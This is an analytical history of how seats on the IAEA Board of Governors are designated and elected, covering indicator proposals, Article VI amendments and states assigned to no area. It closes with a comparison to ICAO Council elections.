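A designated seat does not ensure that the IAEA will accommodate a leading state as it did China. The United States had found this two years earlier. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor near Baghdad that was under IAEA safeguards. At the General Conference in September 1982, a narrow majority rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation in the agency while it reconsidered its membership. It returned in early 1983, after receiving assurances that Israel remained a full member.

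The United States' seat on the Board did not help it in the vote on Israel, because the General Conference decides on credentials. The United States had more leverage as the agency's largest financial contributor, since the agency could not easily replace its money and expertise.

The United States kept its place on the Board during its absence. The Board had designated it in June 1982 for a term running until September 1983, and Article VI has no procedure for withdrawing a designation before the term ends. The United States gave up its vote while it stayed away, but it could return without winning an election, whereas a state with an elected seat might struggle to win it back after a walkout.

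South Africa and the United States don't fit well with the argument that reserved seats are needed because powerful states will leave an organisation unless they have a guaranteed say in running it. South Africa remained a member after losing its seat, and the United States walked out despite having one. The comparison isn't perfect, because South Africa had more to lose by leaving. It depended on foreign suppliers for its reactors, and some of those supplies came with IAEA safeguards attached. Still, the American government cared more about how the agency treated Israel than about its own seat.

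The issue returned in 1985, when Arab states proposed sanctions against Israel over the Osirak attack. The motion did not get the two-thirds majority it needed in the General Conference, which averted another American walkout, according to the Los Angeles Times. The American seat on the Board played no part in that outcome.

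## Attempts to define "most advanced" with indicators, 1969 to 1997

The Statute does not say how to measure advancement, so the Board could replace South Africa in 1977 and make room for China in 1984 without ranking states. From 1969, several governments proposed tests that would make states prove their claim to a seat, as Egypt had wanted in 1955. They proposed indicators, which are quantities such as reactor capacity that can be used to rank states, and later a points system and a list of about 70 items. None of these proposals became binding on the Board.

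### Reactor capacity: Belgium in 1969 and Spain in 1982

In 1969 Belgium told the committee reviewing Article VI that general technological advancement was not enough. It wanted designation to reflect installed nuclear power capacity and a country's part in the fuel cycle, which runs from mining and enriching uranium to making fuel and dealing with it after use. Mayhew describes a proposal with three categories of seats, for installed capacity, fuel-cycle activity and "manifold interests in or contribution to nuclear technology". Installed capacity could be measured, but almost any member could have claimed manifold interests, so the third category was as vague as the wording Belgium wanted to improve.

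Belgium also had something to lose, because other proposals would have abolished its turn in the source-material seats. By February 1970 the committee had eight rival proposals, and most support went to an Italian formula that left "most advanced" undefined. Belgium's text was not among the five that the Board sent to the General Conference that year. Delegations were mainly arguing about how many seats each area should have, and Belgium's proposal, which moved away from geography, did little to settle that.

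In June 1982 Spain proposed rules for both the number of seats and the choice of designated members. The number of seats would equal the IAEA's membership divided by a factor, which the Board would choose and apply equally to every area, plus one designated seat. The designated seats would go to the members with the greatest nuclear generating capacity at the end of the previous year, based on information the agency had verified. Spain expected this to produce 20 designated members in 1983 and 23 by 1987, on a Board of about 43. The Board would have kept growing as states joined, without further amendments.

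Generating capacity had the advantage that power stations are hard to hide and their output is easy to check. But Spain's formula used it only to choose which states filled an area's designated seats. The number of seats depended on how many states the area had, with or without reactors. In 1982 no power reactor was running in Africa, so every African member would have tied at zero. Spain also proposed merging South East Asia and the Pacific with the Far East. Australia, a large uranium producer without a nuclear power station, would then have ranked below Japan and South Korea and level with New Zealand.

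Developing countries largely ignored Spain's formula and kept pressing for more elected seats for Africa and for the Middle East and South Asia. In 1983 Zambia complained that a simple matter of correcting an imbalance had become "the thorny problem of amending Article VI as a whole". By 1985 Spain was proposing a Board of 44 with a set number of seats for each area, including seven designated seats for Western Europe. Belgium gave this qualified support, but the Soviet Union saw no justification for such "radical measures", and Chile warned that Latin America's share would shrink.

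### Argentina's arithmetic and the six models

A working group chaired by Mexico took up these proposals in 1987. The IAEA's *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole*, which contains the group's report, includes an Argentine formula that worked out the seats step by step:

1. The Board should have about a third of the membership. With 113 members, that meant 38 seats.
2. About two-fifths of the seats, or 15, should be designated, and the other 23 elected.
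3. Each of six regions should have at least one designated seat, and none should have half of them. This limited Western Europe and North America, combined in one region, to seven.
4. Each region should have one elected seat for every four members that did not hold a designated seat.

Africa, for example, had 27 members, of which one would be designated. A quarter of the remaining 26 is 6.5, and Argentina's proposal gave Africa six elected seats. The calculation for Eastern Europe came to 2.5, but the region received three because another clause prevented any region from losing seats.

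The formula was clear about elected seats but did not include a way to measure advancement. It would have raised Latin America's designated seats from one to two, so Argentina and Brazil would no longer have had to take turns, but Argentina's text did not explain why the region qualified for a second. The working group made no recommendation.

A second working group, chaired by Brazil, met nine times in 1988 and compared six models for dividing seats among the areas. According to Mayhew, the models used the number of members, population, nuclear power development, research capability, production of source material, and assessed contributions (members' compulsory payments to the budget). The report concluded that its analysis showed "the futility of adopting any single factor" as the standard for an ideal Board.

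The membership figures that Argentina had circulated the year before show how much the choice of factor matters. The last column of the table below divides the 35 seats strictly in proportion to number of members. It is an illustrative calculation, not one of the group's results. Thirds of a seat appear because some seats rotated among several areas.

| Region | Members | Seats in 1987 | Argentina's 38-seat formula | 35 seats shared by membership |
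|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and North America | 25 | 10 | 11 | 7.7 |
| Latin America | 20 | 6 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Eastern Europe | 11 | 4 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Africa | 27 | 5⅓ | 7 | 8.4 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 15 | 3⅔ | 4 | 4.6 |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 15 | 6 | 6 | 4.6 |

Allocating the seats by nuclear power capacity would have had the opposite effect. Western Europe and North America had roughly 70 per cent of the world's reactor capacity in 1988, which would have entitled them to about 25 of the 35 seats. They had only 25 members, so all of them, including Monaco and the Holy See, would have had to serve on the Board. Africa had one nuclear power station and would have received no seats. A model based on source material would have favoured South Africa, which the Board had dropped 11 years earlier.

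Each factor fits one argument for a seat and ignores the others. Membership reflects the equality of states, generating capacity reflects expertise, and assessed contributions reflect the money the agency depends on. The group also wanted to preserve the Board's political balance and keep it small enough to work efficiently, and none of the six factors measures either. The group was therefore right that no single factor was enough, but "futility" is too strong a word, because the group did not show whether several factors together would be.

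The IAEA adopted none of the models. *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole* (1988), the General Conference's resolution on the report, only asked the Board to set up the group again. The one practical result was that the Board opened its committees on technical assistance and on the budget to states without a Board seat, which it could do without amending the Statute.

### A points system

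Experts were already combining several factors in private. The IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995) reproduces a scoring system that three evaluators, Aamodt, Binner and Böhm, drew up in 1989. They extended a 1977 assessment by Goldschmidt, Häfele and Marshall and took account of suggestions from "countries competing for designation". These countries were probably the Western European states that take turns in the thirteenth designated seat, since few other designated seats were open to competition.

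The evaluators gave each country a mark of up to seven on each of seven subjects, then added up the weighted marks, for a maximum total of 217. They sensibly advised treating countries with similar totals as equal, but someone must still choose when two such countries want the same seat.

Natural uranium production had a weight of only 1 out of 31, although source material is the only form of production that Article VI mentions. A uranium producer could reasonably have objected. Niger had told the General Conference in 1977 that it would be absurd if the regions with the principal uranium producers could not make themselves heard on the Board.

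The table shows what would happen if a producer won that argument. It uses the real 1989 weights, but the two countries and their marks are invented. Country A has many reactors and a strong fuel industry but no uranium. Country B has a lot of uranium and good laboratories but little nuclear power.

| Subject | Weight in 1989 | Country A's mark | Country B's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power and industrial capability | 7 | 6 | 2 |
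| Fuel cycle | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Safety and radiation protection | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Research | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| International collaboration | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Other applications, such as medicine and agriculture | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Natural uranium production | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total with the 1989 weights** | | **140** | **122** |
| **Total if uranium has a weight of 7** | | **140** | **164** |

Country A leads by 18 points with the 1989 weights. If uranium counts as much as nuclear power, Country B leads by 24 points on the same marks. Country B also leads if all seven subjects count equally. The right weights depend on what the seats are for, so they cannot be determined from the technical facts. An agency that needs uranium should give it more weight than one that mainly inspects reactors.

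### New criteria in the 1990s

In 1991 another working group considered changing the wording of Article VI. The IAEA's *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole* (1991) records the view that members would first have to discuss technical criteria thoroughly, which would almost certainly be "an extremely difficult exercise". One participant warned that some countries no longer saw nuclear power as a viable energy source, so governments might one day argue that nuclear technology was irrelevant to choosing Board members.

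The discussion finally took place in 1995, in a consultative group under Ambassador Ok of Turkey. Belgium circulated the 1989 scoring system, which suited Belgium because it got more than half its electricity from reactors and had its own fuel industry. The Philippines, which had told the Board seven years earlier that unequal kinds of membership could not be justified, submitted 13 criteria by Carlito Aleta of its nuclear research institute.

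Aleta left out the ability to build nuclear weapons because the IAEA deals with peaceful uses. Several of his measures adjusted for a country's size, such as nuclear medical centres per million people and research spending as a percentage of national income. These would have helped small, wealthy countries with good hospitals and laboratories. He proposed high marks for a country with a working repository for high-level waste, although no country had one at the time.

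He also wrote that a country should not count as advanced if it did not comply with international nuclear agreements. In a covering letter, the Philippine governor went further, proposing that only members of the NPT or a comparable treaty should sit on the Board. That rule would have excluded India, as well as South Africa in the 1970s. But a country can break its promises and still be technically advanced. It would have been more honest to make compliance an explicit condition of eligibility than to treat it as a form of technical skill.

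The consultative group did not agree on either set of criteria. It accepted that the existing practice of designating members "in alphabetical order" was satisfactory for the time being. This presumably meant that the Board listed them alphabetically without ranking them. Five delegations suggested avoiding the question by adding two places for the most advanced members, which South Korea and Ukraine would fill by informal agreement, and one more designated seat that would rotate among five areas.

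### The 1997 list

In June 1995 the Board had also agreed to set up an expert group on criteria, open to all members and chaired by Japan. The group's list of indicators appears in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997), a report to that year's General Conference. The experts sorted the indicators by how easily they could be assessed, and the table gives the main ones.

| Criterion | Measurable, if statistics exist | Yes or no, or another form of grading |
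|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Number of power reactors, their capacity in total and per person, nuclear share and operating experience; research and other reactors; technology transfers | Ability to design, build, upgrade and decommission reactors, and to make major components |
| Source material and fuel cycle | Production of uranium, fuel and heavy water; capacity for conversion and enrichment; quantity of fuel reprocessed | Uranium exploration; processing low-grade ore; recycling plutonium; treating and storing waste |
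| Radiation protection and safety | None | Independent regulator; use of IAEA standards; monitoring; staff training |
| Research and development | Published papers, patents, researchers with doctorates, budget | Relevant university work; internationally recognised programme |
| Nuclear applications | Radioisotopes produced and used; facilities authorised to use them | Use in medicine, food, agriculture, industry, geology, hydrology and environmental monitoring |
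| International collaboration | Training courses; foreign trainees; experts provided to the IAEA; financial contributions (disputed) | None |
| Safeguards and non-proliferation (disputed) | None | Membership of the NPT and nuclear-weapon-free zones; comprehensive safeguards agreement; export guidelines |

The last criterion also included two indicators that the experts thought would be difficult to evaluate, commitment to peaceful uses and commitment to universal nuclear disarmament. They disagreed on whether to include this criterion or the financial contributions.

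The disagreement over non-proliferation is easy to understand, because the NPT requires comprehensive safeguards agreements only from states without nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom would all have answered "no" on that indicator. Financial contributions had been controversial since 1956, when Denmark tried to make members' contributions count towards designation. This time they would have been easy to measure, because the IAEA knows what each member has paid, but counting them would have raised the question of whether a government could buy a seat.

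The report said there was "a fair measure of support" for the criteria and indicators, but that the experts could not agree on weights. It did not explain why. The most likely reason is that each government could add the things its own country did well to the list without making any other country worse off. Weights would have favoured some countries over others, and most delegations could work out in advance which weights suited them.

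The list left similar choices open even within a single criterion. Total reactor capacity would have put the United States first, but the nuclear share of electricity would have favoured Lithuania, which generated more than four-fifths of its electricity at one Soviet-era plant. Agreeing to include both figures was easy, but anyone using the list to choose between two countries would have had to decide which figure mattered more.

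In April 1997 the Board's chairman proposed that the outgoing Board use the list as guidelines when designating members. He did not want to lose the experts' work, and he doubted that agreement on weights was necessary "or perhaps even possible". Without weights, the Board could not have determined from the list whom to choose, so the list could hardly have been binding. Some of the statistics needed to apply it might not have existed.

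The list would have had a modest effect as guidance. A country with no reactors, fuel industry or research would have struggled to justify a designated seat, but two countries with different strengths could both have cited the list in their favour. The chairman's wider plan would have reduced this problem by giving each area a set number of designated seats, so the Board would no longer have had to compare countries from different areas. The Board would still have had to choose between the leading countries within an area, where the competition was often closest.

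The guidelines were part of a package that would also have enlarged the Board and assigned every member to an area. No part could take effect until the amendment enlarging the Board came into force. Members did not accept the package, so the Board never had to apply the guidelines. The negotiations that led to the 1999 amendment returned to the number of seats and which states belonged in each area.

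## Enlarging the IAEA Board and the stalled 1999 amendment

Governments spent far longer arguing about how many seats the Board should have than about what makes a state advanced. The Board has grown from 23 members in 1957 to 35 today, but the agency's membership has grown much faster. The first three rows of the table use figures Egypt gave the Board in 1983, as quoted by Mayhew.

| Year | IAEA members | Board seats | Share of members with a seat |
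|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 23 | 38% |
| 1963 | 75 | 25 | 33% |
| 1973 | 103 | 34 | 33% |
| 1987 | 113 | 35 | 31% |
| 2026 | 182 | 35 | 19% |

Egypt offered its figures as evidence that the Board was becoming less representative, but in those figures the share of members on the Board fell only in the first six years. Between 1963 and 1973 the Board kept pace with the membership because an amendment added nine seats. The share fell steeply after 1987, as the agency gained another 69 members and the Board did not grow.

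### The 1961 amendment and the African seats

In 1960 the General Conference asked the Board to draft an amendment that would improve the representation of Africa and the Middle East, then a single area. The area's grievance dated from Morocco's defeat in the first elections. In February 1961 South Africa told the Board that this defeat had broken the drafters' unwritten understanding about the seats not tied to an area, and had created "a psychological situation of mistrust". The understanding was bound to be hard to enforce, because the whole Conference elected these members and most delegations had not been in Washington when the drafters supposedly reached it.

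South Africa proposed two more elected seats, one of them guaranteed to Africa and the Middle East. Argentina preferred two more designated seats, one for the same area and one for Latin America, which would presumably have let Argentina join Brazil on the Board every year without standing for election. The Soviet Union wanted to divide the Board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, which would have made political alignment the main qualification for a seat, but it never tabled a text.

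Iraq and Mexico then proposed the version that succeeded. It raised the elected seats from 10 to 12 and guaranteed three to Latin America and three to Africa and the Middle East. Latin America had already won three elected seats in 1957, so it was only guaranteed the number it already held, while Africa and the Middle East went from one guaranteed seat to three. Argentina was the only Board member to oppose the proposal, and Canada said it would vote in favour "without enthusiasm".

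The General Conference approved the amendment by acclamation in October 1961, and at the same session it again passed over an African candidate for the Board. India called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap, the United Kingdom suggested that two African states take part in the Board's work without a vote. Some members called this "second-class membership", but nobody voted against it. Ghana and Tunisia took up the places after the 1962 session, which also failed to elect an African state.

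The amendment took effect on 31 January 1963, and by September Congo, Iran and Morocco held the area's three seats. Delegates had praised the principle but voted for other candidates until the treaty guaranteed the seats. The amendment did not change the designated seats, including the source-material seats that the founding conference had wanted governments to review in 1961.

### The 1970 amendment

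The next enlargement followed from the NPT, which opened for signature in July 1968. Its safeguards obligations meant the Board would soon be judging many more governments. States without nuclear weapons held a conference that summer and asked for a Board with fairer geographical distribution and more room for the views of developing countries. The General Conference told the Board to review Article VI, but the Board could not agree on a text and sent the General Conference five proposals in 1970.

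Two proposals attracted most of the debate. The Western-backed text, based on an Italian draft, provided for 34 members and raised the number of places for the world's most advanced states from five to nine. The Soviet alternative kept five such places on a Board of 31. The Soviet Union argued that a smaller Board would give developing countries proportionately more weight, but the difference was small. Elected members would have held 68 per cent of the seats under the Soviet text and 65 per cent under the Western one. The Western text also offered Africa four elected seats, while the Soviet text offered Africa and the Middle East four or five between them.

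Twenty of the 25 Board members supported the Western text. At the Conference, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia tried to cut the nine places to seven, because they expected two of the extra seats to go to Western Europe. They failed, and the Conference approved the amendment by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions. It took effect on 1 June 1973. That year the Board did designate two more Western European states, Italy and West Germany.

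The amendment also abolished the two source-material seats and the technical assistance seat. The group of leading states grew from five to nine, but the number of designated members fell from 13 to 12 because those three seats were gone and the nine covered more areas, so fewer areas needed a separate member. Elected seats rose from 12 to 22, so elected members outnumbered designated ones for the first time. Africa became an area of its own, and the Middle East was grouped with South Asia.

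The 1970 amendment passed partly because both sides gained from it. Industrial countries got more seats for the most advanced states, and developing countries got most of the new elected seats. Later proposals that offered something to only one side did much worse.

### Twenty years without agreement, 1977 to 1997

In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed adding five elected seats to the Board, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. They also wanted to end the ban on immediate re-election. Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members but 15 per cent of the Board's seats. The Middle East and South Asia had 16 members and 10 per cent of the seats. Pakistan calculated that members in those two areas waited an average of more than nine years between turns on the Board, while members in the other areas waited less than six.

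The United Kingdom doubted that a larger Board would be efficient. The United States argued that technical advancement and financial support for the agency should count alongside geography. Bangladesh replied that the Americans had discovered "a new definition of equitable geographical distribution". Bangladesh had a point, because the designated seats already rewarded advancement, and counting it in the elected seats too would have rewarded the same states twice.

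By 1981 the United States, Canada and several others were saying that the Board did not need to grow. In 1987 an American paper warned that a Board of 44 would find it harder to reach consensus and might turn from an executive body into a legislative one. These were reasonable concerns, but the Board had added China's seat in 1984 without discussing efficiency. Canada even questioned whether it was proper to reopen the issue of elected seats so soon after that decision.

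The industrial countries were also protecting a balance of votes. Belgium said in 1985 that no proposal could succeed unless it preserved the "blocking third", a group with enough votes to stop decisions that need a two-thirds majority, such as the budget. Eastern Europe wanted to keep its position. Latin American governments broadly sympathized with Africa and Asia but worried about their own share.

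In 1978 the sponsors reduced their request to one extra seat for each of the two areas but still could not get agreement. Senegal pointed out that the Conference had adopted the 1970 amendment by a vote, so unanimity was not necessary. But two-thirds of all members must also accept an amendment before it takes effect. On the 1987 figures, that meant 76 of the agency's 113 members, while Africa, Latin America, and the Middle East and South Asia had 62 between them. Even if all three areas had acted together, the other governments could have blocked enlargement by doing nothing.

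In the 1990s the talks became tied to a dispute over which area Israel belonged to. In 1997 the Board chairman proposed a package that included a Board of 41 and a draft list assigning every IAEA member to an area. The list, which the IAEA published that July, placed both Israel and Kazakhstan in the Middle East and South Asia. The chairman stressed that the assignments were "purely for electoral purposes", but this was unlikely to reassure Arab governments, because they did not want to share the group's elections and consultations with Israel. The African Group and Morocco each proposed a rival amendment, and the Conference endorsed none of the three proposals.

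### What governments agreed in 1999

A Japanese proposal broke the deadlock. In July 1998 Kuwait, writing on behalf of the agency's Arab members, called it a good basis for negotiation. Later that month Kuwait said the Arab members could accept "any solution" that did not place Israel in the Middle East and South Asia before a comprehensive peace. In June 1999 Slovenia, which then chaired the Board, proposed that the Conference approve the list of states by area with a 90 per cent majority instead of two-thirds, and that any later change require consensus within every area it affected.

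The General Conference approved the amendment with these safeguards on 1 October 1999. It would give the Board 43 members, 18 designated and 25 elected. Two things must happen before it takes effect:

1. Two-thirds of the agency's members must accept it.
2. The Board must adopt, and the General Conference must confirm, a list placing every member in one of the eight areas. Each vote needs 90 per cent of those present and voting.

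The 90 per cent rule lets quite small groups block a list. The chairman's 1997 list had 125 members, so if all of them had voted, 13 could have blocked it. Fifteen of the 125 were Arab states. Today, with every member voting, four governments could block a list in the Board and 19 could block one in the Conference. The clause that made the amendment acceptable in 1999 is also one of the main obstacles to bringing it into force. When Mayhew asked several states whether a draft list existed, some replied that even having one would be too politically sensitive, and others said there were several.

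The amendment would help the most advanced states more than ordinary members. Designated members would hold 42 per cent of the seats, up from 37 per cent now. Of the 182 current members, 13 are designated and 12 belong to no area, which leaves 157 states competing for 22 elected seats. Eleven of those seats are filled each year, so if states took equal turns, each would be elected about once every 14 years. Under the amendment, 164 states would share 25 elected seats, and each would be elected about once every 13 years.

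### Why the amendment has not taken effect

The first amendment took about 15 months to enter into force, the second less than three years, and the one for China's seat about five years. Governments approved the 1999 amendment 27 years ago, but by 12 June 2025, 68 members had accepted it and 120 were needed for it to enter into force, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025).

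The threshold is two-thirds of the membership at any given time, so it rises as the agency grows. In 2007 it was 96, and 47 states had accepted the amendment. Over the next 18 years another 21 states accepted, but the threshold rose by 24, leaving the amendment further from entry into force.

But membership growth explains only part of the delay. Even if the threshold were two-thirds of the 125 members on the 1997 list, or 84, the amendment would still be 16 acceptances short. Governments also lost interest early. Of the 68 that have accepted, 41 did so by the end of 2004, and only San Marino, Kazakhstan and Belgium accepted between 2015 and 2022.

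The next table compares the IAEA's record of acceptances with the areas in the 1997 draft list. Six of the 68 accepting states were not on that list, so the table covers the other 62.

| Area in the 1997 draft list | States listed | Accepted by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 23 | 23 |
| Eastern Europe | 20 | 15 |
| Latin America | 20 | 8 |
| Africa | 27 | 7 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 18 | 5 |
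| South East Asia and the Pacific | 8 | 1 |
| Far East | 7 | 2 |
| North America | 2 | 1 |

Every Western European state on the list has accepted the amendment, but only about a quarter of the African states have. Of the five countries that began the campaign for more seats in 1977, Libya and Pakistan have accepted it, while Bangladesh, Egypt and Nigeria have not. The five states that have accepted it in the Middle East and South Asia include Israel, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which that area's group had not admitted.

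The pattern has several possible causes. The dispute over Israel may have discouraged some Arab governments, and some states now argue that the amendment no longer reflects the agency's membership. Ratification also takes parliamentary time, and a government gains nothing from it until more than 50 others ratify too. The IAEA seems to think limited capacity is part of the problem, since it offers members help with the legislation. The amendment can fail even though none of this amounts to a campaign against it.

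Several leading states have not accepted it either. Australia, China, India, Russia and the United States all hold designated seats, and none was on the 2025 list of acceptances. The United States answered Iran's criticism of the Board by pointing to the amendment, but this answer is less convincing because the United States has not accepted the amendment. These five states have little to gain, since they already have seats and the amendment would add more members.

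### Arealess states

The IAEA's staff do not assign states to areas, and no group has to accept an applicant. Members that no group has admitted, known as arealess states, cannot stand for election, and they argue that this breaks the Statute's principle of equality. African states have a different complaint, which is that they may wait a long time for a seat.

In 2021 Kazakhstan told the General Conference that it had been trying to join an area group for 30 years. Two years later it circulated a list of 17 states that belonged to no area group, and the Conference encouraged the groups to show "appropriate flexibility". The IAEA records the vote as 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions. The Conference could do little more than encourage the groups, because they control their own membership.

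Sympathetic governments formed a Group of Friends of Arealess States. In November 2024 it suggested that any regional group that had left an application to join unanswered should give up one of its elected seats once, so that an arealess state could take it. A separate paper proposed an area for each of the 17 states, with Israel in Western Europe and Kazakhstan in Eastern Europe. Neither proposal has made progress. Under the first, existing members would have given up a seat to a state they had chosen not to admit, which they had no reason to do.

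The 1999 amendment would assign an area to every IAEA member state that has none. But only four of these 17 states had accepted it by June 2025, and if the other 13 had also accepted, the total number of acceptances would have been only 81.

Kazakhstan got into the Far East group by another route. Shortly before the 2025 General Conference, it announced a run for a Far East seat against the Philippines, whose turn it was supposed to be. Some governments feared that the contest would disrupt the Conference, and after negotiations on the floor they agreed that the group would admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless someone objected before the Board met in November. The Philippines won the seat (IAEA, 2025), and the group later admitted Kazakhstan.

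Geography had little to do with which regional group Kazakhstan ended up in, since the 1997 draft had put it in the Middle East and South Asia and its own supporters had suggested Eastern Europe. Its technical position did not help much either. Kazakhstan is the world's largest uranium producer, and Article VI counts producing source material towards being advanced, yet for three decades it could not even stand for an elected seat. It made progress when it threatened to force a contested vote in an election that was normally arranged in advance, a tactic that a small Pacific member would find harder to use.

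Mayhew points out that although the remaining arealess states and Iran both object to the present Board, most arealess states want governments to bring the 1999 amendment into force, while Iran wants to rethink the Board's structure altogether.

### The 2026 General Conference

The General Conference met in September 2026, and there is no public sign that it moved the amendment forward. Russia's mission in Vienna said the Conference had failed to adopt any of its five customary resolutions, according to RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). Those resolutions probably did not concern the amendment. The Director General has reported on it every second year since 2007, most recently in 2025, so the next report should come in 2027.

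Timor-Leste became the agency's 182nd member at the session, allAfrica reported, raising the number of acceptances the amendment needs to 122. Unless more states have accepted it since June 2025, it is 54 short.

Kommersant lists the 11 members that the Conference elected to the Board, and none is from the Far East group. The Philippines holds the group's one guaranteed elected seat until September 2027, when Kazakhstan will probably have its first real chance to join the Board.

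## How ICAO elects states of chief importance in air transport

Unlike the IAEA, ICAO has no designated seats. All of its member states can vote on which countries are of chief importance in air transport, yet for decades they elected almost the same countries every time.

The rule is in Article 50(b) of the Chicago Convention. When the Assembly elects the Council, it must give "adequate representation" to three categories of state:

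1. "the States of chief importance in air transport";
2. states not already included that contribute most to the facilities international flights need, such as airports, radio beacons and weather stations;
3. states not already included whose election ensures that the Council covers all the major geographic areas of the world.

The article does not specify how many seats each category should have or how the Assembly should identify the states that belong in it. It also does not provide for separate ballots, which the Assembly added through its rules of procedure.

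### From named powers to categories, 1944

Governments began negotiating the Convention in Chicago on 1 November 1944. According to Sand, Lyon and Pratt's *An Historical Survey of International Air Law Since 1944*, the war had improved aircraft and navigation so much that airlines finally seemed able to support themselves. Control of future routes was therefore very valuable.

The conference started with four proposals, from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand, according to ICAO's *Chicago Conference Committees*. The United States wanted an organisation that would set technical rules but only advise on economic questions. Just before the conference, Britain had urged Commonwealth governments to support full international control along the lines of the Canadian draft, according to the Australian cable *Johnston to McVey*. Australia and New Zealand went further and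 wanted an international body to own and run the main long-distance routes. The *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation*, which created a temporary organisation until the Convention came into force, left that idea to a committee to study.

The Americans also began with a list of countries for the council. Adolf Berle, who led their delegation, proposed an interim council of 15 members (*Postwar Aviation*, Southland Times, 1944). Six countries would hold nine of the seats: two each for the United States, Britain and, if it took part, the Soviet Union, and one each for Brazil, China and France. The other six seats would go to regions, with three for Europe, two for the Western Hemisphere, and one for Asia and Africa together. The draft plan for the United Nations, published the month before, had named all six countries except Brazil as permanent members of the Security Council.

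Britain, Canada and the United States then jointly drafted a plan for a board of a president and 14 directors, according to The Spectator's *Air Discussions at Chicago* (1944). By the conference's end on 7 December, the planned Council had grown to 21 members, the Assembly would elect all of them, and the three categories had replaced the list of names.

Canada is the most likely source of the categories. Its government argued at the time for the functional principle, that a country's place in an international organisation should reflect its importance in that organisation's field. This suited Canada, which was important in aviation but had no prospect of a permanent seat on the Security Council. The subcommittee that dealt with the new organisation also worked from the Canadian draft. The phrase "chief importance" had an older model in the International Labour Organization, which had reserved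 seats for states "of chief industrial importance" since 1919.

The reasons the great powers gave up their named seats are partly guesswork. The leading air powers couldn't run a world network without states such as Ireland and Iraq, because an airline needs permission to land at the far end of its route and, in the 1940s, often needed somewhere to refuel on the way. In the IAEA negotiations a decade later, by contrast, a few states had the nuclear material that the others wanted, which gave them a strong bargaining position. The United States had also kept ICAO's economic powers weak, so a Council it did not control was less of a threat to its airlines.

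The first election showed the risk of leaving every seat to a vote. In December 1944 the conference elected the first Interim Council, whose members included Cuba, El Salvador and Iraq, as the Gisborne Herald reported in *Executive Council* (1944), but not India. *Back to the Future*, a history published by IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, describes how Norway's chief delegate offered India his country's seat. Cuba's delegate, who had heard of this only ten minutes earlier and had not consulted his government, then offered Cuba's seat so that Norway could stay. The conference accepted. The voting system was flawed because India's place depended on another state's generosity.

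The closest ICAO has come to a designated seat was the place the Chicago conference reserved for the Soviet Union, which did not attend. The Soviets also missed the first meetings of ICAO's temporary predecessor, whose Assembly held a vote in 1946 to fill the empty seat. Ireland received 32 votes, Argentina 6 and South Africa 1. ICAO attributes Ireland's success largely to its part in a regional meeting on Atlantic aviation earlier that year.

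### The three ballots, step by step

The Assembly elects the whole Council every three years. Rules 54 to 61 of its Standing Rules of Procedure, which ICAO publishes for each election, set out how this works:

1. Soon after the session opens, the Assembly fixes the maximum number of seats for each of the three ballots, known as Part One, Part Two and Part Three. The outgoing Council recommends the numbers. For 2025 it recommended 11, 12 and 13, according to ICAO's *Supporting Documentation for the Election of Member States* (2024).
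2. States have 48 hours from the opening to enter Part One or Part Two. Nobody nominates them, and nobody checks whether they fit the category. A single list covers both ballots, and the Assembly considers every state on it for both unless the state asks to be left out of one.
3. The Assembly votes on Part One within four days of the opening. The ballot is secret. Each state can vote for as many candidates as there are seats, or for fewer.
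4. A candidate needs a majority of the states voting. If more candidates reach a majority than there are seats, those with the most votes win. If too few do, the Assembly holds further ballots among the candidates that fell short.
5. Part Two follows immediately. Candidates that lost in Part One go into it automatically.
6. A pause of about 48 hours follows Part Two. Any state without a seat can enter Part Three during the pause, whether or not it stood before, and losers from the earlier ballots have to apply again. The list of candidates comes out when the pause ends, and the Assembly votes at least 24 hours later.

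If candidates tie for the last place, the Assembly holds another ballot. If that also ends in a tie, the President of the Assembly draws lots to eliminate a candidate.

The number of candidates affects what the voters are deciding. Suppose that 181 states vote and that there are 11 candidates for the 11 seats in Part One. Every voter can support all 11, so the candidates aren't competing with one another, and each needs only 91 votes to win a seat. If a twelfth state stands, all 12 might get at least 91 votes, and the one with the fewest would lose, even if it isn't the least important in air transport.

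The Assembly can also set the three ballots aside. In 1950 only 20 states stood for the 21 seats, so the Assembly suspended the rule and elected them all in a single vote. It did the same in 1953, when 21 states stood. In those years nobody had to decide which Council members were of chief importance. Cost may have kept some governments from standing, because a Council member has to pay for its own full-time representation in Montréal, where the Council and its committees meet for most of the year.

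### "Chief importance" without a definition

None of these rules defines "chief importance in air transport". They set no minimum amount of traffic, list no indicators and create no committee to examine a state's claim. Delegates can base their votes on airline statistics, a promise to swap votes in another election, or dislike of a candidate's government, and because the ballot is secret, they do not have to explain their choice.

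ICAO does measure importance when it divides its budget among members. It bases each member's share mainly on national income, but also partly on the capacity of the country's airlines in tonne-kilometres (one tonne carried one kilometre). It could rank candidates on the same figures, but the election rules do not mention them.

A candidate can therefore campaign on whichever measure makes it look most important. Tonne-kilometres carried by a country's own airlines favour the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, whose airlines mostly carry foreigners between other countries. This measure also favours Ireland, because Ryanair is Irish, although most of its passengers never visit Ireland. Passenger numbers at a country's airports favour countries with large populations and holiday destinations, such as India and Spain. Australia can point out that it manages air traffic over roughly a tenth of the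 world's airspace, much of it ocean, but that sounds more like a contribution to navigation facilities, which would belong in Part Two.

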